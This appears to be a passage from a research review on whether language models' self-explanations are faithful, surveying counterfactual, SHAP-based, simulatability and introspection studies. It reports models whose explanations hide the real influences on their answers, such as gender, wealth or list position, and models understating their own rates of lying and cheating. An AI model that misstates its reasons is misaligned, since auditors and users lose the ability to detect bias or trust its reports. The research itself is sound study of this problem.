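People usually explain decisions in terms of concepts, such as age or experience, rather than single words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests which concepts affect a model's answers and which its explanations mention.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

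Their method makes this comparison for every concept in a question:

1. A second LLM lists the concepts in the question and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed.
2. The model answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the answers stay the same.
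3. The second LLM checks how often the model's explanations present each concept as a reason.
4. Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between the effect and the rate of mention.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man who were helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the question was which of them was generally incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this was undetermined. The results for the two GPT models were:

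| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the correlation between effect and mention in this table is −0.5. Three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate, so Matton and colleagues also use information from the other questions, which gives −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72.

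Both models explained that the description was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, although the description was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models not to judge people in questions that mention social status, and that the explanations hid this.

On 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide and the ranking is uncertain. A model with a higher score may also have a worse fault. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social bias questions, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did.

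### Agreement of attributions

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank developed, doesn't require anyone to write altered questions. It uses Shapley values to compare the parts of the input that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation:

1. Compute the Shapley value φⱼ of each piece j of the input for the model's answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale.
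3. Do the same for every piece of the explanation, and average the results.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the scores for how much each input contributed to the decision are 0.6 for debt, −0.3 for income and 0.1 for the applicant's job. The corresponding scores for its explanation are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The cosine similarity between the two sets is only 0.20, because the decision depends mainly on the debt, while the explanation depends mainly on the job.

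On three tasks, 11 open models had average scores between −0.21 and 0.35. Versions trained for conversation tended to score higher than the originals. But a faithful explanation can still get a low score. For example, to write "Despite a good salary, her debts make repayment uncertain", a model has to draw on the salary, even if the salary had little effect on the decision.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model is self-consistent if its answers and explanations fit together. Faithful explanations should be self-consistent, but a model could also produce consistent answers and explanations through two separate internal processes.

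Existing tests gave very different results when applied to the same models. On one task, the share of a Llama 2 model's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed one test every time and failed another every time. Its output hardly changed when its input did, which counted as resistance to bias in the first test and as a sign that its answers didn't depend on its stated reasoning in the second.

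This is a strong objection to treating any single score as the measure of a model's faithfulness. It matters less to someone who only wants to know how a model behaves, because an explanation such as "I refused because of the debts" can misdescribe the model's internal workings and still correctly indicate what would happen without the debts.

### Simulatability

Simulatability tests directly measure how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied such a test to LLMs. Someone reads a model's answer and explanation, then either predicts what the model will say about a related input or reports that the explanation isn't enough to make a prediction. A good explanation should lead to correct predictions and apply to many inputs.

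High accuracy isn't enough to show that the explanation helped, because the observer might have predicted the answers without it. Newer studies therefore have the observer make each prediction twice:

1. The observer sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the model's answer to the changed input.
2. The observer sees the same information and the explanation, and predicts again.
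3. The model answers the changed input, and the researchers compare this with both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design, as do Mayne and colleagues. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. If observers are already right 95 per cent of the time, they can't gain more than 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

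normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they make no difference, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

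The choice of changed inputs is crucial. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1, an observer can't predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. The answer also depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so it doesn't show whether the explanation was faithful.

### Results for 18 models

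Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. They turned each record into a short description and asked for a yes-or-no prediction or a choice. The changed input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. There were 7,000 such pairs, and five LLMs acted as observers. The following table shows six of the 18 models:

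| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Explanations that misled every observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

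Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalized gains between 11 and 37 per cent. The smallest models gave the least helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently give more helpful ones. More reasoning also made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, were more helpful than the raw reasoning, which averaged 722.

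The topic mattered more than the model. Averaged over all models, the gain was 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of moral choices had a negative normalized gain, such as −30 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

One dilemma involved a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

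In the other datasets, however, hidden social bias wasn't the main problem. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead every observer if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models answered partly at random. To estimate how many, the researchers ran two models repeatedly on the changed inputs and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the most common answer. This observer's normalized gain would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, so randomness explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

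The gains partly reflect the observers' own weaknesses. Without explanations, the five observer LLMs wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to between 12 and 20 per cent. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Any sensible argument for the original answer might correct some of these errors, and explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped nearly as much as the model's own.

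### Human observers

All the observers in that study were LLMs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested human observers. They took yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and changed them in seven ways. Three of the methods each used a different LLM to write its own variations, and the other four made specific changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding background facts.

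Explanations raised a weaker LLM observer's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But 28 human participants, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. This normalized gain of about 5 per cent could easily be due to chance, with 100 questions for each type of change. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

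The effect on people also depended on how the questions changed. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question included extra facts, but fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the variation. Participants did well if the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. But persuasive details led some participants to abandon correct predictions. One participant read an explanation comparing postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous.

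LLM observers are a poor substitute for people. In Hong and Roth's study, the LLM observer made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would have produced agreement roughly half the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that an ordinary loan applicant could use it.

### Behaviour in real conversations

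*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for studying unexpected behaviour in real conversations, which are closer to how most people use LLMs than yes-or-no questions about tables of data. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an LLM looks for something odd in them. The LLM then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour, and measures how often it occurs after each edit.

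In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, because the function didn't treat those parameters as a maximum and a minimum.

These experiments can serve as a simulatability test. An observer sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. An edit counts as having an effect if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved by at most 15. The predictions are scored against these measured changes, so scoring them doesn't require assuming that the investigating LLM's explanation is correct.

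The test is difficult. Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that translate a model's internal activations into words or lists of concepts. None of them helped it predict the results better than it could from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. Self-explanations did not reliably help either. Even after models were trained on the results of such experiments, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

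### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit LLMs. They mainly criticise tests that delete or alter parts of an input, and deliberately exclude simulatability. But simulatability tests also rely on changed inputs, so the same objections are relevant to them.

Their first objection is that LLMs are partly random. If a model approves a loan in one run and refuses it in the next, a different answer after an edit may be a coincidence. Most newer tests take this into account. Siegel and colleagues always used the model's most probable output, while Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each question. Mayne and colleagues used only one response per input for their main results, but their estimates suggest that randomness causes a minority of the errors. They add that a perfectly faithful explanation would include the fact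 that the answer could have been different, but no explanation they saw did.

The second objection is that trivial changes in wording can alter an LLM's answer. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts with Qwen 3 32B, and the normalized gain stayed between 26 and 30 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues remove unstable behaviour from their test, such as a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a minor edit. This makes the results more reliable, but it excludes cases where the accurate explanation is that almost anything could have changed the output. The "greyish building" may be one of these cases. If dozens of other irrelevant words would have had the same effect, omitting "greyish" from the explanation is a less serious fault than omitting an applicant's gender.

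Their third objection is that altered inputs are often unnatural, so the model may behave differently on them. It may also recognise patterns in text written by another LLM. Siegel and colleagues kept only the most natural 5 per cent of their insertions, and Matton and colleagues had an LLM rewrite each question to make it realistic. But when Mayne and colleagues applied that method to breast cancer records, it produced records that were medically inconsistent. Their own solution uses pairs of real records, which avoids this problem. It also allows two features to change at once, which can reveal joint effects. It works best for tables with many similar cases; for a letter or a conversation, someone still has to write the altered version.

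Researchers can test an explanation only if they can run an experiment that answers the same question, in which case they don't need the explanation. Better experimental design can't easily solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues point out that explanations would be most valuable where no such experiment exists, such as when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic has used tools that examine a model's internals to investigate questions of this kind. Its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) report the results, usually with warnings about how far to trust them.

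Good results on ordinary tasks also don't show that a model would be honest if it had a reason to conceal its motives. Mayne and colleagues leave this question open.

### How explanations can be both unfaithful and useful

In hint tests, models often fail to mention what changed their answers, while Mayne and colleagues find in simulatability tests that explanations help observers predict a model's answers. These results are compatible because the two kinds of test examine different cases. A hint test selects cases in which an irrelevant cue changed the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions that cue. Simulatability tests cover a broader range of changes, most of them to features that a model could reasonably mention. An explanation can describe the effects of those features well and still omit something else that influenced the answer.

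Suppose an observer predicts an LLM's decisions on 100 altered loan applications and gets 70 right. The LLM's explanations emphasise income and debt, which are the main factors in most cases. After reading them, the observer corrects 14 of the 30 errors but changes 5 correct predictions to wrong ones, so 79 are now right. The normalized gain is 9 out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent, which is similar to the gains for the better models in Mayne and colleagues' study.

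But all 5 of the new errors could involve self-employed applicants, whom the LLM treats differently, though its explanations never mention this. A test that changed only employment status would show the explanations to be unfaithful whenever the decision changed. The lender could use the explanations to predict most of the LLM's decisions, but not to rule out discrimination against the self-employed.

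## Asking a model what drives its decisions in general

A lender can also ask an LLM about its decisions as a whole, such as how much weight it gives to income, debt and employment status when assessing applicants. The answer is a global self-explanation. If it is accurate, the lender learns more from it than from an explanation of one refusal, because it also covers people who haven't applied yet. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, makes a similar distinction. Its "counterfactual explanations" account for the difference between two nearly identical inputs, while its "property descriptions" summarise what many cases have in common.

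The lender can test the explanation "I would have approved the loan without the debts" by running the model once with the debts removed. To test "I give debt about half as much weight as income", the lender needs many decisions and a way to work out from them how much each feature mattered.

### Stated and revealed weights

The usual method comes from research on human choice:

1. Show the model many pairs of options with varying features, and record which option it chooses.
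2. Fit a logistic regression to the choices. Its coefficients are the revealed weights.
3. Check that the regression predicts choices that played no part in fitting it.
4. In a separate conversation, ask the model how heavily it weighs each feature.
5. Compare the stated weights with the revealed ones.

The regression has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ

where p is the probability that the model chooses the first option, dᵢ is the difference between the two options on feature i, and βᵢ is the revealed weight of that feature. The constant β₀ captures any preference for whichever option comes first.

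Suppose the lender's LLM compares pairs of applicants, and its revealed weights are 2 for high income, −1 for debt and −0.5 for self-employment. If two applicants differ only in income, the model chooses the high earner 88 per cent of the time. When asked for its weights on a scale from −100 to 100, it gives 60 for income, −50 for debt and 0 for self-employment. Researchers usually report the correlation between the revealed and stated weights, because the two are on different scales. Here the correlation is 0.95, even though the stated weights leave out the effect of self-employment, the kind of omission an auditor is looking for.

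Revealed weights can also mislead. If the LLM always preferred the applicant with the higher score under the lender's formula, and all kinds of applicant were equally common, the regression would give self-employment a weight of zero, just as partial dependence does. An LLM that correctly stated that self-employment matters, but in opposite directions for high and low earners, would then seem to be wrong. The method works best when a weighted sum describes the choices well, which the third step checks.

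### Rules and broad tendencies

Early studies looked for simpler kinds of self-knowledge. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used simple rules to generate text-classification tasks, then tested whether models that had learned to classify the texts could state the rule. In one test, GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of the ten rules, even after fine-tuning on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better.

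Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe their own broad tendencies, rather than exact rules. They fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour, such as risky or cautious choices, and then asked the models about themselves. The models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although neither the training examples nor the conversation stated them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that either the models may have had some access to their own tendencies, or training on risky choices may also have made them more likely to call themselves risk-seeking. Either way, "risk-seeking" is a coarse description. A lender would want to know how much risk the model accepts and in exchange for what.

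### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett and colleagues adapted the method to test for precise, numerical self-knowledge. They invented 100 agents, each of whom chose between items of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The items differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. Each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and always preferred the item with the higher weighted sum, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

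The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each agent. These 5,000 examples contained the options and the preferred answer, but not the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent. A logistic regression on these choices gave weights that correlated with the assigned ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences.

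Plunkett and colleagues then showed the models further pairs of options and asked for the weight of each attribute in the decision, but not for the decision itself. They asked ten times for each agent, in a new conversation each time, and averaged the answers. The stated weights correlated with the revealed ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Before fine-tuning, the original models gave answers that barely correlated with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights (.10 and −.01). This control was important because a model could have scored well by stating what most people want if fine-tuning had only partly replaced ordinary preferences, such as a liking for large condos.

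A correlation of .54 means that the stated weights account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the revealed ones. If both sets followed a normal distribution, a stated weight would have the right sign about two-thirds of the time. The stated weights were therefore informative, but a buyer who relied on them would often have been wrong about whether a model favoured high or low ceilings.

### Training on accurate reports

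In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on correct answers to the question about weights. They trained the models on 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to .74 and .75.

The correct answers in this training were the weights originally assigned to the agents, not the slightly different ones that the models had acquired. The researchers chose the assigned weights because the differences probably reflected common-sense preferences that the models already had. Rewarding a model for reporting those differences might only have taught it to mix some common sense into its answers.

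The third experiment covered preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 new agents, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and then stated their weights. Training on reports about the original agents improved these statements too:

| Correlation between stated and revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned preferences, before training on reports | .54 | .50 |
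| Assigned preferences, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest such correlation anyone has observed in people is about .80.

### What the design rules out and what it leaves open

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a generally sceptical review of the evidence, calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or repeated them from the fine-tuning data, which didn't describe them. They also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because they made the choices and stated the weights in separate conversations.

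The design doesn't show how the models produced the answers. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may also have given the models a disposition to state the matching weights without examining anything about themselves. Whether such a disposition would count as introspection is disputed.

The third experiment has weaker safeguards than the first. Its preferences weren't random, so an outsider with common sense might have guessed many of them, and the initial correlations of .46 and .40 are not strong evidence of self-knowledge. The improvement after training is harder to dismiss, since training on random weights wouldn't have taught the models what most people want. But it may have taught them how to use the scale, which could account for some of the gain. For example, a model that strongly prefers quiet appliances might first give noise a weight of 80 to mean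 that noise is important, then learn from the training examples that a dislike calls for a negative number.

The experiments also measure stable preferences, not the computation behind a particular answer. All of them involve choices between options with five numerical attributes, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training improves reports about other kinds of decisions.

A model can also learn to apply a set of preferences reliably before it can describe them well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) followed models during training and found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind performance on the decisions, then emerged sharply.

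### Naming the decisive attribute

A more modest question is which attribute mattered most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model gave its choice and named the most important attribute.

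Nobody had trained preferences into these models, so the researchers had to infer them. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others, with several versions of each problem. In a given choice, the contribution of an attribute is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options:

Cᵢ = βᵢdᵢ

The inferred driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice, which isn't always the one with the largest weight. If efficacy has a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.5, and one drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 0.8 and 1.0, so safety is the driver.

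The regression predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on the new problems. A rule that gave every attribute the same weight was 11 per cent less accurate, so the models had consistent priorities. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to drive its choices only 61.0 per cent of the time. When asked in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, the models did about the same, at 61.3 per cent.

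Averaged over the three kinds of choice, the match varied widely between models:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56% | 44% |

The Ministral figures come from two differently trained versions of the model, and the regression also predicted the reasoning version's choices less well.

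The overall figure of 61 per cent is hard to interpret. The inferred driver supports the choice that the regression predicts, but the model made the opposite choice in a fifth of cases. A model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice can't match the driver in those cases, so the practical maximum is about 80 per cent. Guessing would also score quite well. If all the permitted pairs of options were equally common, each option would be better on exactly one attribute in 24 per cent of problems, so there would be only one sensible answer. An observer who saw the choice and picked at random among the attributes that favoured it would match the inferred driver roughly half the time or more.

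Some mismatches also occur where the two largest contributions to a choice are nearly equal. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between these contributions. The named attribute differed from the inferred driver of the model's actual choice in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0 per cent in the quarter with the largest.

Freedman and Toni obtained better evidence by testing the two attributes directly. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the inferred driver differed, they removed each in turn from the descriptions of both options. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0 per cent. When they instead set each attribute to "medium" for both options, the figures were 59.6 and 30.6 per cent.

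Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because the models sometimes chose differently when the researchers repeated or reordered a problem. But chance would affect both figures. When a model's statement and the regression disagreed, the regression was usually better at predicting what would change the decision.

However, the models didn't name attributes arbitrarily. In two control versions of the drug task, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

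### Rankings for a whole task

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, asked nine models to rank every feature in a dataset. The 15 datasets covered subjects such as income, credit, heart disease and reoffending. To measure how much a model relied on feature j, the researchers removed it from every case and ran the model again:

Δⱼ = accuracy with all features − accuracy without feature j

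They then calculated the rank correlation between the model's own ranking and the ranking by Δ.

The correlations varied widely. On the income data, which had 14 features, they ranged from −0.54 for Mistral-7B to 0.55 for Gemma-4B, and none was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On diabetes data, the correlation was 0.95 for a small DeepSeek model and −0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini. Li and colleagues conclude that models can predict accurately while misstating what they rely on.

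The wording of the study's question weakens this conclusion. The researchers asked the models to rank the features by their importance "for predicting the target variable", which is a question about diabetes rather than the model. GPT-4.1-mini answered it well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of each feature's statistical association with diabetes in the data. A doctor asked the same question would also list the known risk factors, whether or not they had influenced the doctor's recent diagnoses.

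The measure of reliance has problems too. Like permutation importance, it can miss a feature that the model uses if using it doesn't improve accuracy. On the income data, removing a feature typically changed GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by only about one percentage point. A ranking of 14 features by such small differences may be mostly noise, and in that case we shouldn't expect any self-explanation to match it.

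*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on real loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. The models estimated the probability that each borrower would repay. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models whether each of 21 features would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The researchers also computed SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 model runs per loan.

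They compared the stated directions with plots of the SHAP values for only two features, and judged agreement by eye, without a score. All three models stated that a high ratio of debt to income counts against repayment. The SHAP values agreed for two of the models, but for Gemma-2-9B they suggested that high ratios raised the estimate. For the loan's sub-grade, a credit rating from A1 to G5, the statements of all three models fitted the plots.

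AlMarri and colleagues write that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but five of these six comparisons showed broad agreement. The study is more useful for showing that a single word can't describe a relationship that changes direction, as Gemma's apparently did. It also shares a weakness with Li and colleagues' study, since the models could answer the question about each feature from general knowledge of lending.

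### Predicting how often a behaviour occurs

A model can also make general statements about its conduct, such as whether it gives in when a user wrongly insists it has made a mistake. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such statements with behaviour on nine evaluations covering bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and other subjects. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in many situations, and asked it to predict those rates. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model could identify where it was most likely to misbehave.

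The predictions improved when the models had more to work with, but remained weak:

| What the model received | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Descriptions of two situations, to say which had the higher rate | 0.22 |
| Its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 |

The study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, these larger models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

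The correlations were low partly because models often predicted that they would never show the behaviour. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0 per cent of the time in every academic subject, so its answers did not show where the problem was worst. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for capable AI agents in general.

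This bias may partly explain why Blandfort and Pawar's results are so much worse than those of Plunkett and colleagues. A preference for low ceilings does not reflect badly on a model, whereas developers train models to avoid admitting to lying. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Plunkett and colleagues asked for the weights in a simple formula, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a behaviour would occur across many conversations, which may depend on details that no short description includes.

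### Whether general and case-by-case statements agree

A model's explanations of individual decisions may contradict its description of how it decides in general. The most direct test would be to ask one model for both kinds of statement about the same decisions, and compare both with what it does. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's general rules about its behaviour match its individual responses. They asked a model what it will and won't write when given a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and then gave it a request from that category in a separate conversation. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. When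 another model used such rules to predict refusals, it scored 36 per cent. Training the first model to make its rules fit its behaviour raised the score to 92 per cent.

Pres and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to that of Plunkett and colleagues, using imaginary coins. They trained a model to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and included that probability in the training for half the coins. For most of the others, the probabilities the model stated fitted its own sequences worse than giving the average for every coin would have (R² = −0.23). R² is stricter than a correlation because it penalises answers that are consistently too high or too low.

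Another approach is to tally the reasons a model gives for individual decisions and compare the tally with the weights revealed by its choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) did this for hotel recommendations. Twelve models repeatedly chose one of five imaginary hotels and gave a reason. The researchers randomised each hotel's price, guest rating, other attributes and position in the list to estimate how much each one influenced the choice.

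The attributes a model mentioned most often were generally those that influenced it most, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But taken together, the reasons also revealed errors that a reader of any single reason would be unlikely to notice. A hotel's place in the list accounted for 4.1 per cent of the total influence, yet the models mentioned it in no more than 0.7 per cent of their reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about 26 percentage points more likely to recommend a hotel when it came first. Belonging to a hotel chain accounted for 2.0 per cent of the influence, but one model mentioned it in up to 55 per cent of its reasons.

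General and individual statements can differ even when both are true. An LLM that followed the lender's formula could truthfully tell one applicant that self-employment had helped and another that it had hurt, and tell the lender that it makes no difference on average. If the lender counted how often each feature appeared in the letters to applicants, employment status would seem to be one of the most important features.

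Agreement between an LLM's letters to applicants and its general account also does not show that the statements are true, because the LLM could leave self-employment out of both even if it affects the decisions.

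## Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

An LLM's explanations can be consistent, and even accurate, without using information that only that LLM has. The lender could give a second LLM the same file and decision and ask it to explain the refusal. If the second LLM's explanation were just as good, the first's would be no more than an informed guess that any outsider familiar with lending could make.

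Most philosophers accept that people can know their own minds in a way nobody else can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which other people can only infer from someone's face, words or physiological measurements. Similarly, a model would have privileged access if it knew something about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs did not.

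Researchers use the word "introspection" for at least three different claims:

| Claim | What it means for the lender's LLM | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-description | It states correctly that debt counts against applicants | Its statements match its decisions |
| Privileged access | It describes its decisions better than an outsider can | It beats other models that have the same evidence |
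| Self-monitoring | Part of the network represents the network's own internal states, and the statement comes from there | Tests that simpler processes would fail, and evidence from inside the network |

If a lender only wants to predict a model's decisions, an accurate self-description from the model is enough. Plunkett and colleagues' experiments on stated weights are evidence that models can describe themselves accurately. They don't show that a model has an advantage over outsiders, because anyone with enough of its choices could recover the same weights by regression.

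### Sarkar's argument

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Advait Sarkar gives a general reason to doubt that LLMs have privileged access. A true account of how a model produced an output has to draw on facts about that process, such as the training data, the weights or the activations. But an LLM writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else. If it can't draw on those facts as it writes, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

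One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. They took this answer as a check on the earlier output, but ChatGPT had generated it in the same way.

The argument is weakest in its "if" clause. An LLM's activations depend entirely on its weights and the text so far. When the lender asks the LLM why it refused an applicant, the LLM processes the same file with the same weights, so it recomputes the activations that led to the refusal, and later steps of the computation can use them. An outside model with different weights doesn't recompute those activations. Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees that the explanation uses this information, but that doesn't show that it never does.

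Sarkar also contrasts self-explanations with explanations from LIME and SHAP, which have a real connection to the model. But that connection can come entirely from running the model on altered inputs. If an LLM could work out internally how it would answer an altered input, its self-explanations could have a similar basis.

### Models that predict themselves and each other

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether LLMs can do this. Their main experiment compares a model with an outsider that has studied it:

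1. Record model A's answers to many short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence or a choice between two business decisions.
2. Fine-tune A to answer questions about these answers, such as what the second character would be, or whether A would choose the option that makes more money.
3. Fine-tune a different model, B, on the same questions about A.
4. Test both on new kinds of prompt.

The training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and the test used six other datasets. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Each question was about a property of the answer because a model could reproduce the answer itself just by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked".

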